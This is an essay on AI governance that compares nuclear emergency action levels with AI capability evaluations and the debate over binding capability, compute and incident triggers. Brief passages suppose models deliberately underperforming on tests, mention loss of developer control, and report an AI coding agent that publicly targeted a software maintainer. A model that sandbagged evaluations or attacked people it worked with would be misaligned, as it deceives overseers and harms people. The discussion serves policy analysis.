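# Nuclear emergency indicators and AI capability evaluations: what a binding AI trigger would need

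## How nuclear emergencies are declared and AI capabilities are tested

Every operating nuclear power plant in the United States keeps a list of conditions that oblige its staff to declare an emergency. Engineers write the list and set its thresholds in advance. When an instrument reading or another observable fact matches an entry, the staff declare the emergency and notify state and local governments, and a planned response begins. Some people want AI governance to work in a similar way. Developers would test what their models can do, and would have to make a declaration to government if a result exceeded a threshold set beforehand. These people mostly have in mind the ability to automate AI research, because a model that can do that work could help build its own successors.

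### Classes, conditions and thresholds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, recognises four classes of emergency. Their definitions appear in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), a handbook from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. A Notification of Unusual Event covers a potential drop in the plant's level of safety, or the start of a security threat, with no release of radioactive material that would need an offsite response. An Alert covers an actual or potential substantial drop in safety, with any release limited to a small fraction of the doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises protecting the public. In a Site Area Emergency, plant functions that protect the public have had major failures or probably will, but doses beyond the site boundary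 are not expected to exceed the EPA levels. In a General Emergency, the core is melting or badly damaged, or soon will be, containment may fail, and doses well outside the site may exceed the EPA levels.

The class determines the response. An Unusual Event does little more than bring the operations staff to readiness, while a General Emergency starts protective measures for the public. NEI states explicitly that a scheme can err by setting the class too high as well as too low, since an evacuation can itself hurt people.

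An initiating condition is an event or plant condition that warrants a given emergency class, such as a release that would give somebody offsite more than a certain dose. Control room staff cannot see that dose, so each initiating condition comes with one or more emergency action levels (EALs), which NEI defines as pre-determined, site-specific, observable thresholds. Once an EAL is met, the staff treat the initiating condition as met and declare the corresponding class. If several EALs are met at once, they declare the highest class among them, so two EALs at the Alert level still lead to an Alert.

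The Emergency Director, who makes the declaration, can still use judgment, but has more freedom to declare an emergency than to withhold a declaration. The Director may declare on judgment alone if the situation fits the definition of an emergency class, and should declare early if a threshold is about to be crossed. NEI specified in advance the narrower grounds for not declaring after a threshold is crossed. They cover planned work that goes as planned, a brief excursion during the plant's normal response, and a condition that an operator corrects before the Director has finished making the declaration.

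What makes all this binding is slightly roundabout. As NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) explains, federal regulations require every plant's emergency plan to contain a standard scheme of classes and action levels, and they require the plant to follow its plan. They do not supply the numbers. NEI writes a generic scheme, each plant adapts it to its own design and location, and the NRC reviews the result. The current industry guidance is Revision 7 of the NEI handbook, known as NEI 99-01, which NEI issued in September 2024 and the NRC endorsed in September 2025. Endorsement makes it one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and a plant may propose another. (The class definitions above come from Revision 6; NEI (2024), in its summary of the changes, lists none to them.)

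The surrounding regulations may change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC issued a proposed rule that combines 17 changes to reactor licensing and oversight, according to Power Magazine. The NRC announced that one of these changes would make performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types.

### One release, followed through

Suppose the reading on a radiation monitor in a plant's ventilation stack rises above its listed value at 10:00 a.m. The relevant initiating condition for an Alert is a release that gives an offsite dose above 10 millirem to the whole body, or 50 millirem to the thyroid. Ten millirem is one percent of the 1,000 millirem at which the EPA begins to advise protecting the public. The matching EAL is met when any listed monitor reads above its listed value for 15 minutes or longer. The plant's engineers calculated that value beforehand by working back from the dose,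 assuming certain weather and a certain mix of radioactive substances.

The crew first checks whether the reading is real. NEI asks for a valid indication, meaning one verified well enough to leave "no doubt regarding the indicator's operability". Operators can check the instrument channel, compare a related or redundant instrument, or send someone to look. If they have already closed off the release path and the flow past the monitor has stopped, the reading no longer counts. If they detect a release in progress and cannot tell when it began, they assume it has already lasted the full 15 minutes.

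If the reading is valid and the release that began at 10:00 continues, the EAL is met at 10:15 and the Emergency Director declares an Alert. If it is clear at 10:08 that the release will last more than 15 minutes, the Director should declare the Alert then rather than wait until 10:15. The plant must be able to notify the responsible state and local agencies within 15 minutes of the declaration, which means by 10:30 if the Alert is declared at 10:15.

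The listed value is a stand-in for a dose, but someone may also have estimated the dose directly from the actual weather and the plant's actual condition. NEI instructs plants to classify on that estimate once they have it, because the true dose may be higher or lower than the monitor value implies. The listed value is therefore a fixed threshold only until a better estimate is available, which matters for the comparison with AI.

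The same arrangement applies to larger releases, with higher thresholds of 100 millirem for a Site Area Emergency and 1,000 for a General Emergency. Revision 6 also had a lower threshold, under which a release above twice the plant's ordinary limits for an hour was an Unusual Event. NEI deleted this threshold in Revision 7, saying that such a small loss of control did not reasonably require an emergency declaration.

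### The 15-minute limit

The EAL in that example specifies a duration of 15 minutes, and the staff also have 15 minutes to assess, classify and declare. The two periods run at the same time, so if a crew has watched a high reading since 10:00, its assessment time ends at 10:15, not 10:30.

The 15-minute limit for staff to declare an emergency began as advice. In 1985 the NRC warned plants about two badly delayed declarations or notifications, and in 1995 it told its own inspectors that 15 minutes was a reasonable goal. It reasoned that classification schemes had matured enough for staff to finish in that time once they had the indications, and that a delay of up to 15 minutes would barely affect the wider response. The industry then adopted the goal in a voluntary performance indicator. Plants met it well in drills but less well in real events. NRC (2011) counted 13 cases between 2000 and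 2009 in which a plant declared inappropriately late or not at all. None of these called for measures to protect the public, but the agency saw no reason to expect the next one to be as mild, so it wrote the limit into its regulations.

The NRC considered a strict performance requirement, under which missing the 15-minute deadline would be a violation, but chose a less rigid capability requirement. The plant must establish and maintain the ability to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after indications reach the operators, and must then declare promptly. If operators delay a declaration because they are doing something more urgent for public safety, the NRC can accept the delay, provided that it did not deny state and local authorities the chance to act and that the plant could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause. The agency had also said that the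 15 minutes are not a grace period for fixing the problem to avoid declaring. This is in slight tension with the allowance for conditions corrected before a declaration, so NEI limits the allowance to fast-moving situations in which the operator corrects the condition before an emergency can be declared.

Some EALs depend on an analysis, such as a dose calculation or a chemistry sample, and for these the time limit starts only when the result is available. A slow analysis can therefore delay the declaration without breaching the limit. Revision 7 removed one such EAL, which relied on samples of liquid releases. NEI explained that collecting samples and analysing them in a laboratory could take several hours, and that any release large enough to matter would already have triggered other EALs.

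### Symptoms, barriers and events

The stack monitor EAL is what NEI calls symptom-based. It relies on a quantity that plant instruments measure over a range, such as core temperature, coolant level or radioactivity in a release. Operators may see an abnormal reading before they know what has gone wrong.

Barrier-based EALs also rely largely on instruments, but staff use the readings to judge the condition of three barriers that keep radioactive material in the reactor from reaching the environment: the metal cladding around the fuel, the pressure boundary of the reactor's coolant system, and the containment building. Staff judge whether each barrier is intact, potentially lost or lost, and the emergency class depends mainly on how many are affected. In the 2012 handbook, the loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant boundary gives an Alert. The loss or potential loss of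 any two barriers gives a Site Area Emergency. The loss of two barriers and the loss or potential loss of the third gives a General Emergency. The advantage over a single reading is that the count relates directly to how much protection remains between the fuel and the public.

Event-based EALs name an occurrence, such as an earthquake, a toxic gas release, or a failure of the automatic system that shuts the reactor down. Some need no instrument. For example, a plant declares a Site Area Emergency when its security shift supervisors report an attack inside the protected area. For earthquakes, plants normally use a seismic instrument that shows whether the shaking exceeded a level set in the plant's design. Revision 7 adds a backup for when that instrument is out of service. According to NEI, the plant then declares an Unusual Event if people in the control room feel what may be an earthquake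 and the shift manager or Emergency Director confirms it by whatever means they think appropriate.

Nuclear emergencies can be declared because of events as well as measurements that cross a threshold, though the popular picture includes only the measurements. An AI trigger modeled on this scheme could just as easily be based on events, but most discussion about AI has focused on measurements, specifically capability evaluations.

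### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Suppose a developer wants to know how much of its research engineers' work a new model could take over. The evaluators first choose tasks that stand in for that work, such as finding the fault in a failed training run or speeding up slow code. They prefer tasks with checkable results, which biases the sample from the start because much research can't be checked against a known answer.

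Next, the evaluators connect the model to software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again, because a language model alone only produces text. They give it instructions and a budget of computing time or money, and decide how many attempts it may have. They may also train it further on similar problems. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

The evaluators then run the model on each task, usually several times, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They score the attempts with an automatic check where one exists, and otherwise with human graders or another model. They combine the scores into a summary, such as the share of tasks solved. Finally, they compare the summary with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer or a rule calls for stronger measures.

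That last comparison is difficult because someone has to argue that the score shows the ability named in the threshold. A threshold worded as an ability ("can do the work of a research engineer") resembles an initiating condition, because it describes what people care about. A score of 70 percent on a certain set of tasks resembles an EAL. At a nuclear plant, the argument linking an EAL to its initiating condition is written and reviewed before the plant relies on the number.

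One summary that recurs in the debate is the time horizon, a measure popularised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Evaluators have skilled people do the tasks and record how long they take, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A standard form of the curve is

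P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1. It would complete about 89 percent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 20 percent of those that take eight. The two hours are the person's time; the model might finish in five minutes. And a two-hour horizon does not make a model dependable on two-hour tasks, since by definition it fails half of them.

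### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

Nuclear plants respond to emergency indicators by declaring an emergency. In AI, the response depends mostly on documents that developers write for themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will identify and handle catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in older industries, including nuclear power. Their ideal is a rule that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must also reach a set level. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, the company pauses development or deployment.

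The frameworks they read in 2025 mostly fell well short of that. For major steps such as a pause, most developers wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. They tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several judged their own risk relative to what competitors were doing, so if one company lowered its standards, the standard for others could loosen too.

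Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. These scores call for some caution because they measure what companies put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do, and because they compare a young field with industries that have decades of practice. But outsiders can rely only on a trigger that is in writing, so the wording is the right thing to grade here. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

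Two jurisdictions had by then given the frameworks some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, covering internal use of models as well as public release, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. These duties attach to the framework as a document. Neither is a duty to declare an emergency when a capability score crosses a line. (The EU Act does contain one fixed number, but it counts the computing power used in training, not what the model can do.)

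The Californian fine comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, in which a plant must follow a plan it wrote itself. In the nuclear case, though, federal regulations require the plan to include thresholds, and the NRC reviews them. A Californian developer that promised to notify the government at a stated score could be fined for staying silent. If the developer promised only to consider its options, a regulator would have very little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that even with a promise to notify, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

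## Three views on whether an AI test result should force a declaration

Neither California nor the EU obliges a developer to declare an emergency when a model's test score passes a set threshold, and people who study AI governance disagree about whether any government should. Some would make a capability threshold binding. Others would treat test results as evidence for a decision that someone must still make. A third group wants a binding trigger but would base it on something easier to observe than capability, such as the computing power used to train a model or an incident that has already happened.

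### Binding thresholds on capability

The case for deciding in advance is that when a worrying result arrives, the company has already spent a great deal on the model, its competitors are close behind, and almost any result leaves some room to argue that the danger is small. Even people who oppose strict rules accept this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to find a level of risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set beforehand may prevent this.

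Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, made an early attempt to work out where the limits should go. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he discussed if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. He called X a tripwire capability and sketched six of them. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned cyberattacks, one concerned mass persuasion, and one concerned the automation of AI research. (He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

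Karnofsky reserved tripwires for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or need long preparation, since a developer can just adopt a safeguard that is quick and cheap. He also looked for very large potential damage, meaning either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

AI research qualified because success at it could speed up further AI research. He estimated that a leading company had no more than a few hundred people on frontier research, and that a model able to stand in for them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then outpace the available safeguards, and a lead of a few months over rivals could become a very large one. A model would trigger the tripwire if it could do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it dramatically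 sped up AI progress, through whatever mechanism, compared with 2022 to 2024. A test of the model could measure only the first condition, because the second concerns the pace of work at a company or across the whole field.

Existing tests were too easy to settle whether a model had such abilities, so Karnofsky proposed pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeded might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the ability, and act. Simpler tests could still give reassurance, because a model that fails at something the limit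 eval requires would presumably fail the limit eval too. He acknowledged that limit evals are harder to create for AI research, where many important tasks take months and need large computing budgets, though he expected practical tests to become reasonably representative with time.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to nuclear practice by fitting it into an official emergency system. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Under the proposal, developers would set dangerous capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires, then test their models at set intervals to see how close they are to those thresholds. When a model crossed a threshold, the planned safeguards would follow automatically, to avoid "the chaos of formulating responses during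 a crisis". China already requires public generative AI services to register before release, and the proposal would make registration depend on having such a policy and passing the tests. Each policy would name several thresholds above the current model's ability. Zhang and colleagues describe a milder version in the EU's Code of Practice, which has developers define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and estimate when theirs might reach it.

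Zhang and colleagues want the thresholds backed by law because companies have not reliably kept their voluntary promises. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. METR's policy director responded that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without triggering a response at any single moment. Zhang and colleagues concede that thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has anticipated and can measure.

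Older industries offer some support for acting early. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. They compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, while companies have to prove that their products are safe enough. They want strict thresholds for advanced AI too. But their survey includes Britain's nuclear regulator, which mostly does without such thresholds and instead judges, plant by plant, whether the operator has reduced risk as far as is feasible.

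Some proposals go as far as setting red lines that no developer may cross. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries discussed these in a closed session in London in December 2025, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* collects the ideas that drew notable support, though not full consensus. One idea was to tighten restrictions automatically when AI reached a capability milestone, which could also justify slowing or stopping development. Participants feared that if capabilities advanced in leaps, there might be no time to assemble the kind of safety argument that regulators expect in aviation. The milestones were "yet to be defined", and participants noted that one for self-improvement would be hard to define. AI already helps to improve AI by degrees, so some people will find any line arbitrary.

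That objection is fair, but it applies to nuclear thresholds as well. Nothing special happens to a person at 10 millirem, or to a release at 15 minutes. A threshold on a continuous scale can still work if people agree on it beforehand and can measure well enough to tell whether it has been crossed.

### Judgment informed by thresholds

Anthropic's experience with binding itself to capability thresholds is the most concrete evidence against them. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised stricter safeguards once a model exceeded certain capability levels. It replaced that design in February 2026, explaining that the pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave the example of biology, where its models came to pass most of the quick tests. The company could then no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests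 were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Similarly, a nuclear crew that cannot tell when a release began assumes that the full 15 minutes have passed. An uncertain result therefore does not by itself make a binding rule unworkable, provided the rule specifies what to assume when the result is unclear. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to convince governments and other companies to act, and its uncertainty weakened its case.

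Anthropic now publishes goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report that assesses capabilities, threats and safeguards as a whole, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this structure.

Only part of this experience applies to a threshold set by law. Anthropic also attributed the change to a political climate hostile to regulation and to safeguards at the higher levels that a single company would find very hard or impossible to achieve. A rule that bound every developer would help with the safeguards, since no developer would fall behind by obeying it, but it would not reduce the ambiguity.

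The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky argued for the changes and now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) were more ambivalent. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

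Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the same centre, had made a more general argument for judgment two years earlier. They distinguish between the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk it poses. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative, while risk is what society cares about. A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. But nobody can yet estimate this reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, people don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

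Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They are more willing to rely on capability thresholds, which they call a key trigger for extra safeguards and even a pause. They also warn that under a strict rule, a company that can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable may be tempted to produce a low estimate of the risk instead.

They suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might then have the power to veto the decision. They count this as a way for a threshold to inform a decision. Someone could therefore reject every automatic pause and still support compulsory notification, so much of the disagreement is about what a declaration would trigger. An AI declaration with consequences as light as those of an Unusual Event could rest on a much less reliable measurement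 than one that halted a company's work.

At a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, people from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI developers and officials, and some participants warned about borrowing from nuclear power. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Aviation regulators can require that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants thought such numbers would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and constantly changing, with little accident history, and because they are general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

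This warning is about accident probabilities, whereas an emergency action level describes what the crew will observe once something has gone wrong. A shortage of accident statistics is therefore less of a problem for setting one. The generality of AI is a bigger obstacle, because a model that can automate AI research might lead to many different harms or to none. A stack monitor guards against one well-understood harm, and engineers can calculate the dose that corresponds to a reading, but nobody has a comparable calculation for such a model.

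### Triggers that are easier to observe

Computing power is attractive as a trigger because developers can forecast it before training begins and measure it easily. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government before developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute. This came close to forcing a declaration when a threshold was crossed, although companies were declaring a project rather than an emergency. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk.

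Training compute is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Participants in the London session added that better algorithms may deliver the same capabilities with less computing power, in which case more capable models would gradually fall under a fixed limit. Training compute also doesn't reflect what a company does with the finished model, such as running thousands of copies to do research.

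A government could also monitor the company instead of testing the model. Karnofsky suggested that developers track how fast their models improve and look for signs of acceleration. The London participants discussed compulsory disclosure of large computing jobs, partly so that regulators could see more during periods of very fast progress. These measures don't depend on whether a test resembles real research. But they can detect an acceleration only after it has started, and it may have other causes, such as a large increase in spending.

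Binding law has gone furthest on incident reporting. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But these laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that under SB-53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. International health rules are stricter and require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

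Gomez and colleagues designed an alternative with eight criteria in a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing law puts the subject out of scope, as it may for military uses. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: assistance with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other incidents, the assessor considers whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. Depending on the answers, the assessor escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert, or discards it.

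The team tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents, asking where each would have triggered it and on what evidence, then varied the details to see when the answer changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to nothing. A spying campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool triggered escalation at once. The mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, eventually did too. A single image might have fallen below the severity threshold, so the case depended on the rule for grouping related incidents. One alert concerned an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens, and the other an AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The team discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

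This trial was useful but easy. The team chose the incidents, already knew the facts, and had no independent standard for the right answers. Applying the severity scale also took more judgment than a flowchart suggests. Under the scale's quantified descriptions, neither the Grok images nor a case of psychological harm among chatbot users reached the escalation level in any single category of harm, so the team had to judge the combined effect to escalate them. None of the ten incidents involved a model automating AI research, which might not cause any incident until late.

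One finding that does carry over to AI research is that some harms are continuous, with no clear start or end. OpenAI, for instance, reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An ordinary incident trigger for such a harm would either stay on permanently or never go off. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI's contribution to AI research is also continuous and already under way, so a trigger based on an abnormal change in pace might seem less arbitrary than one based on a level of ability. It would need a reliable baseline, and the companies would have to supply the data for it.

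### Five disputed questions

Supporters of the three positions disagree about accuracy, elicitation, meaning, timing and gaming, and on each of these evidence could change their minds.

Accuracy here means that repeated measurements would put the same model on the same side of a threshold. If independent teams nearly always agreed, the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic describes would shrink, and the case for leaving the decision to judgment would weaken. If model after model landed within the margin of error, supporters of binding thresholds would have to accept frequent false alarms or attach the trigger to something else. Compute is already easy to count, but supporters of compute thresholds should worry about evidence that the same amount of computing power produces much more capability each year.

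Elicitation is a separate problem, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Karnofsky wanted evaluations to come close to the best performance anyone could get from the model. If scores level off after a reasonable effort, a rule can require that much effort, and a score below the threshold is then informative. This would also weaken the case for using compute or incidents as triggers, which appeal partly because they need no elicitation. If scores keep rising as testers put in more effort, a low score gives little reassurance, and supporters of binding capability thresholds should reconsider.

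Even an accurate score from a thorough test should force a declaration only if it predicts what happens outside the test. The best evidence would come from companies whose models had crossed a proposed threshold for automating research. If their research then sped up markedly while other companies' did not, people who favour judgment would have good reason to let the score force a declaration. If little changed, the score should remain one consideration among several. Supporters of compute or incident triggers should accept test scores as the trigger if the scores predicted the acceleration better than their own measures did.

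A binding threshold needs tests that finish early enough for someone to act. Anthropic's laboratory trial is evidence against such a threshold, and a record of inexpensive tests that flagged abilities months ahead would be evidence for it. The case for judgment would be weaker if company leaders usually waited when results were ambiguous. Anthropic did not wait in May 2025, but it was then operating under a policy with fixed thresholds, so this is weak evidence for unconstrained judgment. Incident triggers depend on smaller incidents happening before a catastrophe, so their supporters would have to abandon them for any danger whose first clear sign was irreversible harm.

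Any trigger also gives somebody a reason to game it. A developer could tune a model to a test, split up a training run to stay under a compute limit, or keep quiet about an incident. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it. A model might also underperform deliberately. If outside testers with full access reproduced the companies' scores, binding capability thresholds would look safer. If they kept finding that models reported just below a threshold were above it, that would favour measures that outsiders can check. Judgment can be abused too, because a company with no fixed threshold can proceed without falsifying anything. Supporters of judgment would need to show that decisions made without a fixed threshold have been no more lenient than those made with one.

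## How nuclear alarm thresholds are set and kept accurate

Nuclear engineers set thresholds in two different ways. When an emergency action level depends on a radiation monitor, they start from a dose and calculate the corresponding reading, using assumptions about the weather and the release that may be badly wrong in a real emergency. When a threshold automatically starts safety equipment, they estimate each error the instrument could make and leave enough margin to cover the combined error. An AI trigger could copy either approach. Both begin with calibration, but the one for emergency action levels requires much less accuracy from the instrument.

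### Calibration

To calibrate a radiation detector, technicians expose it to a radiation field of known strength and record its reading. They then adjust the detector or note a correction factor. They repeat this at several strengths, because a detector that is accurate at low levels may read too low in a strong field.

Plant staff know the strength of the radiation field they use for calibration because somebody has compared it with a better-known one. In the United States, these comparisons lead back to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the national standards for measuring radiation. A calibration laboratory might measure its radioactive source with an instrument that NIST has calibrated, and a plant might then buy a source that the laboratory has measured. The plant's source is traceable to the national standard if every comparison in the chain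 has a documented uncertainty. These uncertainties accumulate, so the plant's reference is always a little less certain than NIST's.

In this example, which uses illustrative plant numbers, a monitor draws air from a ventilation stack past a detector. To calibrate the monitor, technicians fill its chamber with gas containing 0.01 curies of radioactive material per cubic metre. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The detector registers 2,000 counts per minute above the natural background at that concentration, and 10,000 at 0.05 curies per cubic metre. Its response is therefore 200,000 counts per minute for each curie per cubic metre, at least over that range.

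That figure holds for the gas used in the test but may not hold for others, because radioactive isotopes emit radiation of different energies and a detector may pick up some more readily than others. To interpret a reading from a mixture, engineers need to know or assume what it contains.

Detectors also age, so technicians recheck them. Between full calibrations, they can hold a small source of known strength against the detector and check that it still gives the same reading, allowing for the source's decay. In a 2022 draft of Revision 7 of its handbook, NEI told plants to make sure instruments used for EALs get periodic calibration checks. Plants installed most of these instruments for other purposes, so the people writing an emergency scheme may not know how the plant maintains each one.

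AI evaluators have no equivalent of the reference source, because no model's research ability is known independently of the tests. But even for a radiation monitor, calibration establishes only how much radioactivity is in the stack. Engineers must separately calculate the dose a person outside the fence would receive.

### From a dose to a reading

The calculation starts from the whole-body dose for each emergency class, which is 10 millirem for an Alert, 100 for a Site Area Emergency and 1,000 for a General Emergency. NEI has engineers assume that a person is exposed for one hour at a fixed place the plant uses to separate onsite from offsite doses, which in this calculation is the site boundary.

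Engineers also need the flow of air up the stack, the extent to which the weather dilutes the release before it reaches the boundary, and the dose rate that a given concentration of the assumed isotopes would produce. The full relation is

D = C × F × X × K × T

where D is the dose in millirem and C is the concentration in the stack, in curies per cubic metre. F is the flow of air, here 50 cubic metres per second. X is the concentration at the boundary for each curie per second released, here 0.00001 curies per cubic metre. K is the dose rate from the assumed mix of isotopes, here 200,000 millirem per hour for each curie per cubic metre. T is the exposure time of one hour.

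For an Alert, engineers work backwards from 10 millirem:

1. To deliver 10 millirem in an hour, the dose rate at the boundary must be 10 millirem per hour.
2. The air at the boundary must then contain 10 / 200,000 = 0.00005 curies per cubic metre.
3. To produce that concentration in the assumed weather, the stack must release 0.00005 / 0.00001 = 5 curies per second.
4. With 50 cubic metres of air leaving each second, each cubic metre must contain 5 / 50 = 0.1 curies.
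5. At 200,000 counts per minute for each curie per cubic metre, the monitor will read 20,000 counts per minute.

The plant therefore lists 20,000 counts per minute as its Alert threshold for this monitor. The same steps give the two higher thresholds.

| Class | Dose at the boundary | Concentration in the stack | Monitor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 millirem | 0.1 curies per cubic metre | 20,000 counts per minute |
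| Site Area Emergency | 100 millirem | 1 curie per cubic metre | 200,000 counts per minute |
| General Emergency | 1,000 millirem | 10 curies per cubic metre | 2,000,000 counts per minute |

Each step multiplies or divides by a constant, so the readings have the same 1 to 10 to 100 ratio as the doses. This works only if the engineers assume the same weather and isotopes for all three classes, as NEI instructs. Some methods can still produce overlapping values for different classes, which engineers then have to adjust so that the classes escalate in a logical order.

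The EAL requires the reading to last 15 minutes, but the dose calculation assumes the release lasts an hour. If the monitor stays at exactly 20,000 counts per minute and the crew declares an Alert after 15 minutes, a person at the boundary has received at most about 2.5 of the calculated 10 millirem. The threshold therefore relies partly on a prediction that the release will continue, which no one can confirm when the crew declares the Alert.

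The thyroid absorbs radioactive iodine and has its own dose limit, five times the whole-body limit. The assumed mix of isotopes determines which limit a release would reach first. If the mix gave the thyroid 8 millirem for every millirem to the whole body, the thyroid dose would reach its 50-millirem limit when the whole-body dose was only 6.25 millirem, and the Alert reading would fall from 20,000 to 12,500 counts per minute. Some states base protective measures on the dose to a child's thyroid instead of an adult's, and NEI has plants adjust the thyroid figure to match. Plants also measure the dose at different distances. Two plants with identical monitors and releases could therefore correctly calculate different thresholds.

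Engineers can take the assumed weather and isotopes from the method they use to estimate doses in an emergency, or from the plant's offsite dose calculation manual. The manual contains approved methods for setting effluent monitors and estimating doses in normal operation. If an emergency action level (EAL) relies on the manual, a change to the manual could leave the EAL out of date. At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, staff who want to change the manual must first get a review from five departments, including emergency planning and operations, and the review must cover any effect on the plant's EALs.

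### When the assumptions are wrong

Suppose the monitor reads 20,000 counts per minute on a windy day, when the air dilutes the release three times as much as the engineers assumed. X is then a third of its assumed value, and the true dose is 3.3 millirem instead of 10. The wind doesn't change the reading, because the monitor measures what leaves the stack. Under these conditions, the dose would reach 10 millirem at a reading of 60,000.

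On a still night, the crew could declare too late. With a third of the assumed dilution, a reading of 20,000 would mean a dose of 30 millirem, and the dose would already have reached 10 millirem when the monitor read about 6,700. Perfect calibration would not prevent this delay, or stop the crew from declaring too readily on the windy day.

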